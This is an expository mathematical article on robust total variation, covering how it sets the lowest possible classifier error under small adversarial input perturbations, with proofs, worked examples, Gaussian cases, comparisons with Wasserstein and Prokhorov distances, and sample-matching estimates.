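# Estimating robust total variation from samples: why the cost grows exponentially with dimension

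## Adversarial error, total variation and sampling

Robust total variation measures the difference between two probability distributions while ignoring small displacements of the data. In machine learning, it determines the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach when an attacker may alter each input slightly. Someone who knew both distributions could in principle compute it, but in practice people have only samples, perhaps a few thousand photographs of each class, and must estimate it. Unless the distributions satisfy strong assumptions, the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

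### Classification under attack

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, such as "car" or "bicycle" to every photograph. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) mentions the example of a road sign with a few changed pixels.

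*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) describes the usual model of such attacks. A learner receives labelled training examples and chooses a classifier h. A new example x is then drawn at random, along with its true label. An attacker who knows both x and the label replaces x with some x′ from a permitted neighbourhood of x. The learner receives only x′ and has to recover the label. The attacker does not tamper with the training data, which is a different problem called poisoning.

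Let there be two classes, equally likely, and let P and Q be the distributions of the inputs in the first and the second class. The attack budget r is the greatest distance by which the attacker may move an input. The adversarial error of h is the probability that the attacker can make h fail:

adversarial error of h = ½ · P(some x′ within r of x has the label "second") + ½ · Q(some x′ within r of x has the label "first").

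An input counts as an error if h mislabels any point within distance r of it, even if h labels the input itself correctly. When r = 0, the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

The optimal adversarial error is the lowest adversarial error over all classifiers, with no limit on their form or computation. It depends only on P, Q and r. It never exceeds ½, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is right half the time under any attack.

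In a small example, the inputs are single numbers, P is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and Q is the uniform distribution on the interval from 1.1 to 2.1. Any classifier with its boundary in the gap makes no ordinary errors. If the attacker has a budget of 0.1, a boundary at 1.05 fails on the inputs of P above 0.95 and the inputs of Q below 1.15. These make up 5% of each class, so the adversarial error is 5%.

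No classifier can have an adversarial error below 5%. To see why, we can pair each x between 0.9 and 1 in the first class with x + 0.2 in the second. The attacker can move both points to x + 0.1, where any label is wrong for one of them. The pairs cover 10% of each class, and the classifier gets at least half of these points wrong under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues build their general theory on this observation about pairs. A classifier that labels the lower half of the gap "second" and the upper half "first" makes no ordinary errors but has an adversarial error of 10%.

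So a perfect score on unaltered data does not show how well a classifier does under attack. Dohmatob adds that the best ordinary classifier need not be the best one under attack, using the example of two one-dimensional Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same variance and different means. The best ordinary boundary lies halfway between the means. A formula that Bhagoji and colleagues derive for Gaussian data implies that this boundary remains optimal under attack while the budget r is less than half the distance between the means, so the example works only for larger budgets. The attacker can then push more than half of each class across the boundary, and giving every point the same label does better. In several dimensions, the best classifier can change at much smaller budgets. If the attacker may shift every coordinate by up to r, a coordinate in which the class means differ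 by less than 2r becomes useless for telling the classes apart, while one with a larger difference remains partly useful.

### Total variation and the Bayes error

With no attacker, the optimal error has a classical formula. It rests on the total variation between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of [P(A) − Q(A)].

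The value is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when some set contains all of P and none of Q. Let A be the set of inputs that a classifier labels "first". The classifier errs on the part of P outside A and on the part of Q inside A, so its error is

½(1 − P(A)) + ½Q(A) = ½(1 − [P(A) − Q(A)]).

To choose a classifier is to choose A, and the error is smallest where the difference in square brackets is largest. The lowest possible error, known as the Bayes error, is therefore

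Bayes error = ½(1 − TV(P, Q)).

Total variation has a second form, and the attacker enters through that one. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of two random points X and Y such that X, taken alone, has distribution P and Y, taken alone, has distribution Q. Two independent draws are one coupling. There are many others, since the definition leaves open how X and Y depend on each other. Total variation equals the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two points differ:

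TV(P, Q) = min over couplings of Pr(X ≠ Y).

For any coupling and any set A, P(A) − Q(A) is at most the probability that X lies in A while Y does not. X and Y differ whenever this happens, so P(A) − Q(A) is at most Pr(X ≠ Y). The rest of the proof constructs a coupling that reaches this bound, and an example with three possible outcomes is enough to show how.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
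| Q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last row adds up to 0.7. With probability 0.7, we draw one outcome in proportion to that row and set both X and Y equal to it. The remaining 0.3 of P is all at a and the remaining 0.3 of Q is all at c, so otherwise we set X = a and Y = c. X and Y therefore differ with probability 0.3. The set {a} gives the same number, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the two forms agree. The Bayes error is ½ · 0.7 = 0.35.

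Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity*, call the sum of the smaller of P and Q at each point their statistical similarity. It equals 1 − TV, which is also the highest probability that coupled draws from P and Q agree. Half of it is the Bayes error when the two classes are equally likely. Robust total variation modifies the coupling form of TV by counting a pair only if X and Y are more than ε = 2r apart. Pydi and Jog, in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019), confirm that their formula for the optimal error under attack reduces to the Bayes error when the attack budget is zero.

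Conventions differ between papers. Some define total variation as twice the quantity above, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Dohmatob gives each class a total mass of ½, so the Bayes formula holds only after rescaling both masses to 1.

The link between error and total variation also changes when the classes are not equally likely. For classes with weights w₁ and w₂, *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the Bayes error as ½ − TV(w₁P, w₂Q), where total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences. Unequal weights require a larger change when there is an adversary. The weighted distributions have different total masses, so no ordinary coupling can pair them completely, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) extends the theory of couplings to cover this case.

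### What samples can reveal

People do not observe P and Q directly, so they compute an estimate from n independent draws from each. The sample complexity of an estimation problem is the smallest n that guarantees a stated accuracy with a stated confidence for every pair of distributions under consideration, for example an error of at most 0.05 with probability 95%.

For one fixed classifier this number is modest. Each fresh test example either falls to some permitted move or does not, so the adversarial error is the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the observed frequency estimates it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, 738 test examples give the accuracy and confidence just mentioned. The dimension of the inputs does not appear in the calculation. (To decide whether a successful move exists may be laborious, but that is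 a matter of computing and not of data.)

The optimal adversarial error is a minimum over all classifiers. For any given sample, some classifiers fit it by accident, so the minimum error on the sample can be far below the true minimum. Ordinary total variation has the same problem. Suppose that P and Q are the same continuous distribution, so the true total variation is 0 and the Bayes error is ½. If we draw a sample from each, the two samples have no points in common, however large they are. The total variation between the samples is therefore 1, and the estimated Bayes error is 0.

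Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, explain that the empirical estimate of total variation fails because a continuous distribution is at the maximum distance from any finite sample of itself. They also cite a theorem of Devroye and Györfi that, for every method of estimating a distribution from a sample, there is some distribution for which the estimated probability of some set is off by more than ¼, however large the sample. Sriperumbudur and colleagues conclude that total variation can be estimated consistently, with an error that vanishes as the sample grows, only if the distributions are restricted.

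A positive threshold ε helps because two sample points can be paired if they lie within ε of each other, even if they do not coincide. The matching estimate pairs as many points as possible under this condition. How well this works depends on how large a sample must be before such neighbours appear.

Two other difficulties are easy to confuse with this one. The first is computational. Bhattacharyya and colleagues assume a complete description of P and Q and ask how fast a computer can calculate their similarity. Calculating it exactly is intractable in general (#P-hard) even when the coordinates are independent, although they give a fast approximation for that case. The second is learning. Bhagoji and colleagues separate the lowest possible loss under attack from the number of examples needed to come close to the best classifier in a given family. A moderate sample may be enough to find that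 classifier but not to estimate how far it falls short of the optimum over all classifiers.

### Counting cells

The number of samples needed before neighbours appear depends on the size of the space the data occupy, which can be measured by its covering number and its packing number. The covering number is the smallest number of cells of a given diameter needed to cover the space, where a cell's diameter is the greatest distance between any two of its points. The packing number is the largest number of points that fit in the space with every pair more than a given distance apart.

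Packing and covering numbers bound each other, up to a factor of two in scale. Points more than ε apart must lie in different cells of diameter ε, so the packing number at ε is at most the covering number at ε. Conversely, if no further point can be added to a packing, every point of the space lies within ε of some member, and the balls of radius ε around the members cover the space. These balls have diameter at most 2ε, so the covering number at 2ε is at most the packing number at ε. *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure* states the same relations for balls of a given radius. Covering numbers are used to prove upper bounds on the number of samples needed, and packing numbers are used to prove lower bounds.

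Cutting each axis of the d-dimensional unit cube [0, 1]^d into ten equal pieces divides the cube into 10^d cells of side 0.1. If the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate, each cell has diameter 0.1. No division into sets of diameter at most 0.1 can use fewer, because each such set has volume at most 0.1^d and the cube has volume 1. The packing number at this scale is also 10^d. Ten values spaced 1/9 apart on each axis give 10^d points, and any two of these points differ by more than 0.1 in some coordinate.

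There are 100 cells for d = 2 and ten billion for d = 10. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image, so the corresponding cube has 10^3072 cells. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images in ten classes, and two classes together have 10,000. If 10,000 points were spread evenly, there would be 100 in each cell of the square, one for every million cells of the ten-dimensional cube, and one for every 10^3068 cells in 3,072 dimensions.

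Cells with a side of 0.1 are not especially small for this purpose. That side corresponds to ε = 0.1 and an attack budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale the files use for each colour value. Ordinary straight-line distance requires even more cells. A cell's diagonal is √d times its side, so for d = 3,072 a cell with a side of 0.1 has a diagonal of about 5.5. Cells would have to be 55 times narrower along every axis to have a diagonal of 0.1.

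Covering a ball involves the same exponential growth as dividing up the cube. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, and the lecture notes *Packing and Covering Numbers* use this to show that covering a ball of radius 1 requires at least 10^d and at most 21^d balls of radius 0.1. Bellman called such growth the curse of dimensionality. Photographs occupy only a small part of the cube, and only the cells where P or Q has some probability matter, but one would have to know or assume how many of those cells there are.

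The optimal adversarial error therefore depends on a distance between two unknown distributions. Dohmatob remarks, based on theorems of Harel and Mannor, that the number of samples needed to estimate this distance is typically exponential in the dimension, both for the matching estimate and for any other algorithm.

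## The definition of robust total variation and its link to adversarial error

Let d(x, y) be the distance between two inputs, and let ε be the threshold within which two inputs count as confusable. The robust total variation between P and Q at threshold ε is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the paired points lie more than ε apart:

TV_ε(P, Q) = min over couplings of Pr(d(X, Y) > ε).

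At ε = 0 this is ordinary total variation. A larger threshold makes more pairs acceptable, so the value never rises as ε grows.

The definition uses optimal transport, the theory of how to rearrange one distribution into another at the least cost. A coupling is the transport plan, which specifies how much of the mass at x moves to y. For TV_ε, moving a unit of mass costs 0 up to distance ε and 1 beyond it, however far the mass moves.

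In the earlier three-outcome example for ordinary total variation, P gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Q gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Now suppose a, b and c lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and ε = 1. The earlier coupling moves 0.3 of the mass from a to c, a distance of 2, so 0.3 of the mass still moves farther than ε. A better coupling moves 0.3 from a to b and another 0.3 from b to c. It moves no mass farther than 1, so TV₁(P, Q) = 0. This coupling moves mass at b even though P and Q already agree there, so we cannot compute TV_ε by simply cancelling the mass the two distributions share and pairing off the rest.

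### The dual form

A single coupling is enough to show that TV_ε is at most some number. To show that it is at least some number, one would have to rule out every better coupling, and a dual formula makes this possible. For a set U of inputs, let U^ε be U enlarged by ε, that is, the set of all points within ε of U. Then

TV_ε(P, Q) = supremum over closed sets U of [P(U) − Q(U^ε)],

where the supremum is the least upper bound. This is a theorem of Strassen from 1965.

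One half of the theorem has a short proof. If X lies in U and Y lies within ε of X, then Y lies in U^ε. So P(U) is at most Q(U^ε) + Pr(d(X, Y) > ε) for every coupling, and therefore P(U) − Q(U^ε) is at most TV_ε for every set U.

For the other half, suppose first that P and Q each consist of n points of weight 1/n. Draw an edge between a point of P and a point of Q if they are within ε of each other. Bhagoji and colleagues observe that in finite spaces the duality is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem on such graphs: the largest number M of edges that share no endpoint equals the smallest number of points that touch every edge. The M edges give a coupling of cost 1 − M/n. Choose M points that touch every edge, k of them in P, and let U be the other n − k points of P. Every edge from U ends at one of the M − k chosen points of Q, so Q(U^ε) is at most (M − k)/n. Hence P(U) − Q(U^ε) is at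 least (n − k)/n − (M − k)/n = 1 − M/n, which is the cost of the coupling. Since this difference can't exceed the cost of any coupling, both the set and the coupling are optimal.

Pydi and Jog's *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* extends the finite case to general distributions by approximating P and Q with finite distributions and taking the limit.

The earlier example with uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [1.1, 2.1] illustrates the duality. At ε = 0.2, we found pairs that cover 10% of each class, so TV_0.2 is at most 0.9. With U = [0, 1], the enlarged set runs from −0.2 to 1.2 and contains 10% of Q, so TV_0.2 is at least 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

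### Proof of the error formula

The optimal adversarial error for two equally likely classes and an attack budget r is

optimal adversarial error = ½(1 − TV_{2r}(P, Q)).

We first show that no classifier does better. Take any classifier and any coupling, and suppose that the paired points X and Y lie within 2r of each other. Their midpoint lies within r of both, so the attacker can move either of them there. As in the example with the two uniform distributions, any label at that point is wrong for one of the two, so the classifier fails on at least one point of every such pair. Averaging over the coupling gives

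P(the classifier fails on X) + Q(the classifier fails on Y) ≥ Pr(d(X, Y) ≤ 2r).

The left side is twice the adversarial error. For the best coupling, the right side is 1 − TV_{2r}(P, Q).

The dual form gives a classifier that comes close to this bound. We choose a closed set U for which P(U) − Q(U^{2r}) is nearly TV_{2r}(P, Q), then label every point within r of U "first" and every other point "second". The attacker cannot push an input that starts in U out of the "first" region, so the classifier fails on at most 1 − P(U) of the first class. It fails on an input of the second class only if the attacker can bring that input within r of U, so the input must start within 2r of U. That happens with probability at most Q(U^{2r}). The adversarial error is therefore at most ½(1 − [P(U) − Q(U^{2r})]), which we can bring as close to ½(1 − TV_{2r}(P, Q)) as we like by our choice of U. Bhagoji and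 colleagues show that some classifier attains the optimum exactly.

For the two uniform distributions and r = 0.1, the formula gives ½(1 − 0.9) = 5%, as before. The set U = [0, 1] gives a classifier with its boundary at 1.1, and U = [0, 0.9] gives one with its boundary at 1.0. Both classifiers have an adversarial error of 5%, as does any classifier with its boundary between these two.

The proof does not address measurability. The probability that a classifier fails is defined only if the set of inputs on which it fails is measurable, and enlarging a set can make it non-measurable. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* proves that enlarging a Borel set (the standard kind of measurable set) can produce a set that is not Borel, but that the enlarged set still has a well-defined probability. The error formula therefore holds for all classifiers with Borel regions. Pydi and Jog had earlier proved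 it only for closed regions, in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*.

An optimal coupling also yields an optimal attack. Wherever two paired points are within 2r of each other, the attacker moves both to their midpoint, and leaves all other points alone. The altered distributions P′ and Q′ then agree on all the mass in those pairs. In the three-outcome example with r = ½, the attacker can move the first class from 0 to 0.5 and from 1 and 2 to 1.5, and the second class from 0 and 1 to 0.5 and from 2 to 1.5. Both classes then have half their mass at 0.5 and half at 1.5, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

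Pydi and Jog prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that TV_{2r}(P, Q) is the smallest ordinary total variation between any P′ and Q′ that an attacker can produce by moving the mass of P and Q, respectively, by at most r. So an attacker who must choose P′ and Q′ before seeing the classifier can cause as much error as one who sees the classifier first.

But such an attacker may need to randomise. In Dohmatob's example, one class has a third of its mass at each of −ε, 0 and ε, the other has half at −ε and half at ε, and the attacker may move points by up to ε/2. The attacker can make the two classes identical by moving the mass at −ε and ε inward to −ε/2 and ε/2 and splitting the mass at 0 evenly between those two points. If all the mass at a point must move together, the closest the attacker can get is a 2/3 to 1/3 split of the first class against an even split of the second, which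 leaves a total variation of 1/6.

### Spaces without midpoints

The first half of the proof uses a point within r of both X and Y. Such a point exists if the space has the midpoint property, meaning that any two points have a third exactly halfway between them. Euclidean space has this property, and so does any space whose distance comes from a norm, such as the largest difference in any coordinate. The formula can fail in spaces without it.

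In an extreme case, every two different points lie at distance 1. An attacker with a budget of ½ cannot move anything, so the optimal adversarial error is just the Bayes error. Yet every pair of points lies within 2r = 1, so TV_{2r} = 0 and the formula would give ½. The second half of the proof never uses midpoints, so ½(1 − TV_{2r}) remains an upper bound on the optimal error in every metric space. There is also a lower bound that needs no midpoints. If X and Y lie within r of each other, the attacker can move one onto the other, and the classifier must again fail on one of them. In general, then,

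½(1 − TV_r(P, Q)) ≤ optimal adversarial error ≤ ½(1 − TV_{2r}(P, Q)).

The problem is milder for digital images, whose colour values are whole numbers with nothing between adjacent values. If the distance is the largest difference in any colour value and the budget r is a whole number of steps, the formula still holds. Any two images within 2r of each other then have a third within r of both, which can be found by rounding down the halfway value in each coordinate. With a budget of half a step, the attacker cannot change the image, and the formula fails as before.

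Bhagoji and colleagues avoid the issue by replacing distances with sets. For each input x, the set N(x) contains the inputs that the attacker can turn x into, and a pair x, x′ has cost 1 when N(x) and N(x′) have no point in common. The error formula is then exact under mild continuity conditions on N, whether or not midpoints exist, and it also covers attacks that no distance can describe.

### Origins and conventions

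Harel and Mannor (2012) introduced the quantity in *The Perturbed Variation* to test whether two distributions are similar, a purpose unrelated to attacks. Classical two-sample tests instead test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Harel and Mannor give the example of two men of similar build, whose gaits should be similar but not identical. The user sets ε to the amount of variation that is harmless in the application.

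In 2019 Bhagoji and colleagues reached the same quantity through work on adversarial examples, without citing Harel and Mannor, and proved the error formula. In *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (December 2019), Pydi and Jog credit Bhagoji and colleagues with a similar result and give a shorter proof based on Strassen's theorem. In 2020 Dohmatob named the quantity "adversarial total variation", extended the lower bound to more general attacks, and pointed out that the quantity is the same as the perturbed variation. Because of this link, Harel and Mannor's theorems on sample size could be applied to adversarial robustness.

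These papers do not index the quantity by the same radius.

| Work | Notation | Attack budget | Distance within which a pair is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harel and Mannor | PV(P, Q, ε, d) | no attacker | ε |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | C_N ∘ C_N^⊤ | β | 2β |
| *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* | D_ε | ε | 2ε |
| Dohmatob | TV_ε | ε | ε |

Here the subscript always means the distance between the paired points, as in Harel and Mannor's definition, and an attack budget of r corresponds to ε = 2r.

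In the last row of the table, Dohmatob bounds the error under attacks of size ε from below by ½(1 − TV_ε). This is the bound that doesn't require midpoints, so it is correct, but it can be far too low. For the two uniform distributions and a budget of 0.1, no pair lies within 0.1 except the two endpoints, so TV_0.1 = 1 and the bound is 0, while the true optimum is 5%. Dohmatob also remarks that the reverse inequality holds in spaces with midpoints, but this is true only if the attacker's budget is ε/2, the value Dohmatob uses in a later theorem on midpoints.

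### Two radii in the triangle inequality

If P and Q are point masses at distance a, only one coupling exists, and TV_ε is 1 for ε < a and 0 for ε ≥ a. Ordinary total variation is 1 for every a > 0, however small, and Harel and Mannor use this example to argue that it is oversensitive. The example also shows a weakness of the robust version. Its value jumps from 1 to 0 at ε = a, so a tiny error in the threshold or in the positions of the points can switch it between 0 and 1.

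TV_ε is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. Let P, Q and R be point masses at 0, ε and 2ε. Then TV_ε(P, Q) and TV_ε(Q, R) are both 0, but TV_ε(P, R) = 1. Two distributions can each be confusable with a third without being confusable with each other, just as a chain of small changes can turn one photograph into a completely different one. Harel and Mannor had already noted that TV_ε is not a metric when Dohmatob called it one.

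A valid inequality appears once the thresholds add up along with the distances:

TV_{a+b}(P, R) ≤ TV_a(P, Q) + TV_b(Q, R).

To prove it, we take an optimal coupling of P and Q at threshold a and an optimal coupling of Q and R at threshold b. The gluing lemma of optimal transport combines them into a joint distribution of three points X, Y and Z. We draw Y from Q, then draw X from its conditional distribution given Y under the first coupling and Z from its conditional distribution given Y under the second. The pair (X, Z) is then a coupling of P and R. If X and Z are more than a + b apart, either X and Y are more than a apart or Y and Z are more than b apart. The first event has probability TV_a(P, Q) and the second has probability TV_b(Q, R), so the probability that either occurs is at most their sum.

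Two consequences matter for estimation. With b = 0, the inequality implies that replacing Q by a distribution R at ordinary total variation δ from it changes TV_ε(P, Q) by at most δ, at the same threshold. With b = h, suppose that R arises from Q by moving every point by at most h, for example by rounding it to the centre of a cell. Then TV_h(Q, R) = 0, and for every ε ≥ h,

TV_{ε+h}(P, Q) ≤ TV_ε(P, R) ≤ TV_{ε−h}(P, Q).

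Small displacements of the data thus act like a small change in the threshold. A guarantee that compares an estimate with TV at the thresholds ε − h and ε + h has tolerance h. Even when h is small, TV at these two thresholds can differ by as much as 1, for example with point masses.

### Gaussian classes

For most distributions TV_ε has no closed formula. Bhagoji and colleagues found one for Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance matrix, P = N(μ, Σ) and Q = N(−μ, Σ). Suppose that the attacker may add any vector z whose norm ‖z‖ is at most r. Let

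α* = min over ‖z‖ ≤ r of √((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)),

which is the distance from the mean to the midpoint of the classes after the attacker has shifted the mean as helpfully as possible, measured in standard deviations. Let T(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. (Bhagoji and colleagues write Q for this function.) Then

TV_{2r}(P, Q) = 1 − 2T(α*), and the optimal adversarial error is T(α*).

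The proof uses a coupling for one direction and a classifier for the other. For the coupling, let z be the minimising shift. Subtracting z from every point of P and adding z to every point of Q gives Gaussians with means μ − z and −(μ − z), whose ordinary total variation is 1 − 2T(α*). Points that coincide after these shifts originally differed by 2z, which has length at most 2r, so TV_{2r} is at most 1 − 2T(α*).

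The classifier with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) labels x by the sign of wᵀx. The attacker can lower the score wᵀx of an input from P by at most the maximum of wᵀv over shifts with ‖v‖ ≤ r, which equals wᵀz because z is the minimising shift. The worst-case score of an input from P then has mean wᵀ(μ − z) = α*² and standard deviation α*, so it is negative with probability T(α*). By symmetry, the same holds for Q. This linear classifier reaches the bound, so it is optimal.

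For example, suppose there are 100 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. The mean μ is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in each of the other 99, and the attacker may shift every coordinate by up to r. The best attack shrinks each coordinate of the mean by r, or to zero if that coordinate is smaller than r. This gives α*² = (1 − r)² + 99(0.2 − r)² for 0 ≤ r ≤ 0.2 and α* = 1 − r for 0.2 ≤ r ≤ 1.

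| Attack budget r | α* | TV_{2r} | Optimal adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.23 | 0.974 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.820 | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.576 | 21.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.383 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Without an attacker, the 99 weak coordinates together carry more information than the strong one, but at r = 0.2 they carry none. The choice of distance matters as much as the size of the budget. If r limits the straight-line length of the shift rather than the change in each coordinate, then α* = 2.23 − r, and a budget of 0.2 raises the error only from 1.3% to 2.1%. Shifting all 100 coordinates by 0.2 is a straight-line move of 2, ten times that budget.

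In *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, Pydi and Jog also solve the one-dimensional case with unequal variances. They again guess a coupling and a classifier, then check that the two bounds meet. Suppose both classes have mean 0, and their standard deviations are 2 and 1. The best classifier assigns x to the first class when |x| exceeds a threshold m. At the best m, the first class's density at m + r equals the second's at m − r. Without an attacker, m = 1.36 and the error is 33.9%. For r = 0.25, the best threshold rises to 1.82 and the optimal error is 40.8%. Keeping the old threshold under the same attack would give an error of 42.3%.

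### Comparison with other distances

The p-Wasserstein distance W_p, for p ≥ 1, is the most common distance in optimal transport. Its pth power, W_p(P, Q)^p, is the smallest expected value of d(X, Y)^p over all couplings (X, Y) of P and Q. The ∞-Wasserstein distance W_∞ is the smallest δ for which some coupling puts all pairs within δ of each other. The Prokhorov distance is the smallest ε for which P(U) ≤ Q(U^ε) + ε for every closed set U. By Strassen's theorem, this is the smallest ε with TV_ε(P, Q) ≤ ε.

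These distances can differ widely for distributions on a line:

| Pair of distributions | TV | TV_0.2 | W₁ | W_∞ | Prokhorov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point masses 0.1 apart | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) | 0.383 | 0.311 | 1 | 1 | 0.281 |
| A point mass at 0, and the same with 1% of it moved to 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Harel and Mannor describe the perturbed variation as a compromise between total variation and the Wasserstein distance. Unlike total variation, TV_0.2 does not treat the point masses in the top row as completely different, and unlike W₁ and W_∞, it is not strongly affected by the 1% of distant mass in the bottom row.

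A small Wasserstein distance does imply a small TV_ε. For any coupling, Markov's inequality gives Pr(d(X, Y) > ε) ≤ E[d(X, Y)^p]/ε^p. Applied to the coupling that is optimal for W_p, this becomes

TV_ε(P, Q) ≤ (W_p(P, Q)/ε)^p.

With ε = 2r, the optimal adversarial error is therefore at least ½(1 − (W_p/2r)^p). This bound is often useless. For the two Gaussians in the table, W_p = 1 for every p, so at ε = 0.2 the upper bound on TV_ε is 5^p, although TV_ε never exceeds 1. The optimal couplings also differ. Moving every point of N(0, 1) to the right by 1 is optimal for every W_p, but it is the worst possible plan for TV_0.2 because every point moves farther than 0.2. The best plan for TV_0.2 pairs 69% of the mass within 0.2 and leaves the rest farther apart.

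TV_ε(P, Q) = 0 if and only if W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε, so no classifier can do better than guessing if and only if W_∞(P, Q) ≤ 2r. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) extend this to values above zero in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, showing that TV_ε(P, Q) ≤ ρ if and only if P can be turned into Q in two steps, first moving every point by at most ε and then changing at most a fraction ρ of the mass arbitrarily. The proof takes an optimal coupling, moves the points whose partners lie within ε, and leaves the others for the second step.

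The Prokhorov distance is a metric. Its triangle inequality follows from the two-radius triangle inequality for TV, which implies that if TV_a(P, Q) ≤ a and TV_b(Q, R) ≤ b, then TV_{a+b}(P, R) ≤ a + b. But the Prokhorov distance uses one number as both a distance and a probability, so its value depends on the units of measurement in a way that has no meaning for an attack. Finding what an attacker with budget r can do requires TV_{2r}, which the Prokhorov distance alone does not determine.

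Aolaritei and colleagues call TV_ε at a fixed threshold the "Lévy–Prokhorov pseudo-metric", although it does not satisfy the triangle inequality, as a pseudo-metric must. They use it to keep prediction intervals valid when the test data differ from the calibration data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adopts the same model of shift and presents it as a generalisation of the Wasserstein and total variation distances, but W_∞ is the only Wasserstein distance that this model includes as a special case.

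## Estimating the distance by matching two samples

Suppose we have n inputs from each class and give each of them a weight of 1/n. The robust total variation between these two sets of points is the natural estimate of TV_ε(P, Q). Harel and Mannor compute it in three steps:

1. Join every point of the first sample to every point of the second that lies within ε of it.
2. Find a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of joined pairs in which no point appears twice. Let M be the number of pairs.
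3. Report the unmatched share, 1 − M/n.

A simpler method divides the space into bins and compares how many points of each class fall into each bin. Harel and Mannor argue that no single bin width works. They draw three pairs of distributions on a line and set ε = 0.1, so that TV_ε is 0 for two of the pairs and 1 for the third. With bins of width 0.1, the two distributions in every pair look completely different, and with bins of width 0.3, they look identical. At width 0.2, the distributions in one of the pairs with TV_ε = 0 still look completely different. Matching avoids the problem that two points on opposite sides of a bin boundary count as different however close they are, because it has no boundaries.

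When the samples have different sizes n and m, Harel and Mannor average the two unmatched shares, ½((n − M)/n + (m − M)/m). This average is not the robust total variation between the samples. For example, if both classes consist of a single common point, 1,000 inputs from one and 2,000 from the other give an estimate of 0.25 instead of 0, and larger samples in the same ratio give the same result. Giving the points weights of 1/n in one sample and 1/m in the other, and allowing each point to split its weight among several partners, corrects this. The problem does not arise with equal samples, so from here on n is the size of both samples except where stated.

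### Why whole pairs are enough

A coupling of two samples may split points even when the samples are equally large. Let Z_ij be the share of point i in the first sample that goes to point j in the second. Only joined pairs matter, because the leftover weight is the same on both sides and we can pair it off in any way and count all of it as unmatched. Dohmatob proves the corresponding statement for arbitrary distributions. The task is then a linear program that maximises the sum of Z_ij over joined pairs, where no Z_ij is negative and the shares at each point add up to at most 1.

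Splitting never improves the result. Suppose an optimal solution has fractional pairs, meaning pairs with Z_ij strictly between 0 and 1. If some of them form a loop, it has an even number of pairs, because each step crosses from one class to the other. We can therefore alternately raise and lower Z_ij around the loop by the same amount, which leaves the total at every point unchanged, until some pair reaches 0 or 1. If there is no loop, we follow a path of fractional pairs as far as it goes in both directions. The point at each end has only one fractional pair, so its total is below 1 and can move either way, and we can make the same alternating change along the path. The path must have an even number of pairs, since an odd number would let us increase the overall sum, which is impossible at an optimum. The overall sum therefore stays the same in both cases. Each round removes at least one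 fraction, so repeating this gives an optimal solution in which every Z_ij is 0 or 1, which is a matching.

Harel and Mannor reach the same conclusion from a general theorem. A linear program always has a whole-number optimum if its limits are whole numbers and its constraint matrix is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1. This linear program meets both conditions.

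The argument relies on having two classes. Suppose there are three classes with one point each, all within ε of one another. Giving each of the three pairs a share of ½ yields a sum of 1.5, but a matching can contain only one of these pairs.

### An example with eight points

Let class A have points at 0, 1, 2 and 5 on a line, and class B at 1.4, 2.3, 2.6 and 9, with ε = 0.5. Only two pairs with one point from each class lie within 0.5 of each other, 1 with 1.4 and 2 with 2.3. These pairs share no point, so M = 2 and the estimate is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The corresponding attack budget is r = 0.25, and the lowest adversarial error on the sample is ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.25, or two of the eight points misclassified.

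The estimate falls in steps as the threshold grows:

| Threshold ε | Matched pairs | Estimate | Lowest adversarial error on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 to below 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 to below 1.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 to below 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 4 and above | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

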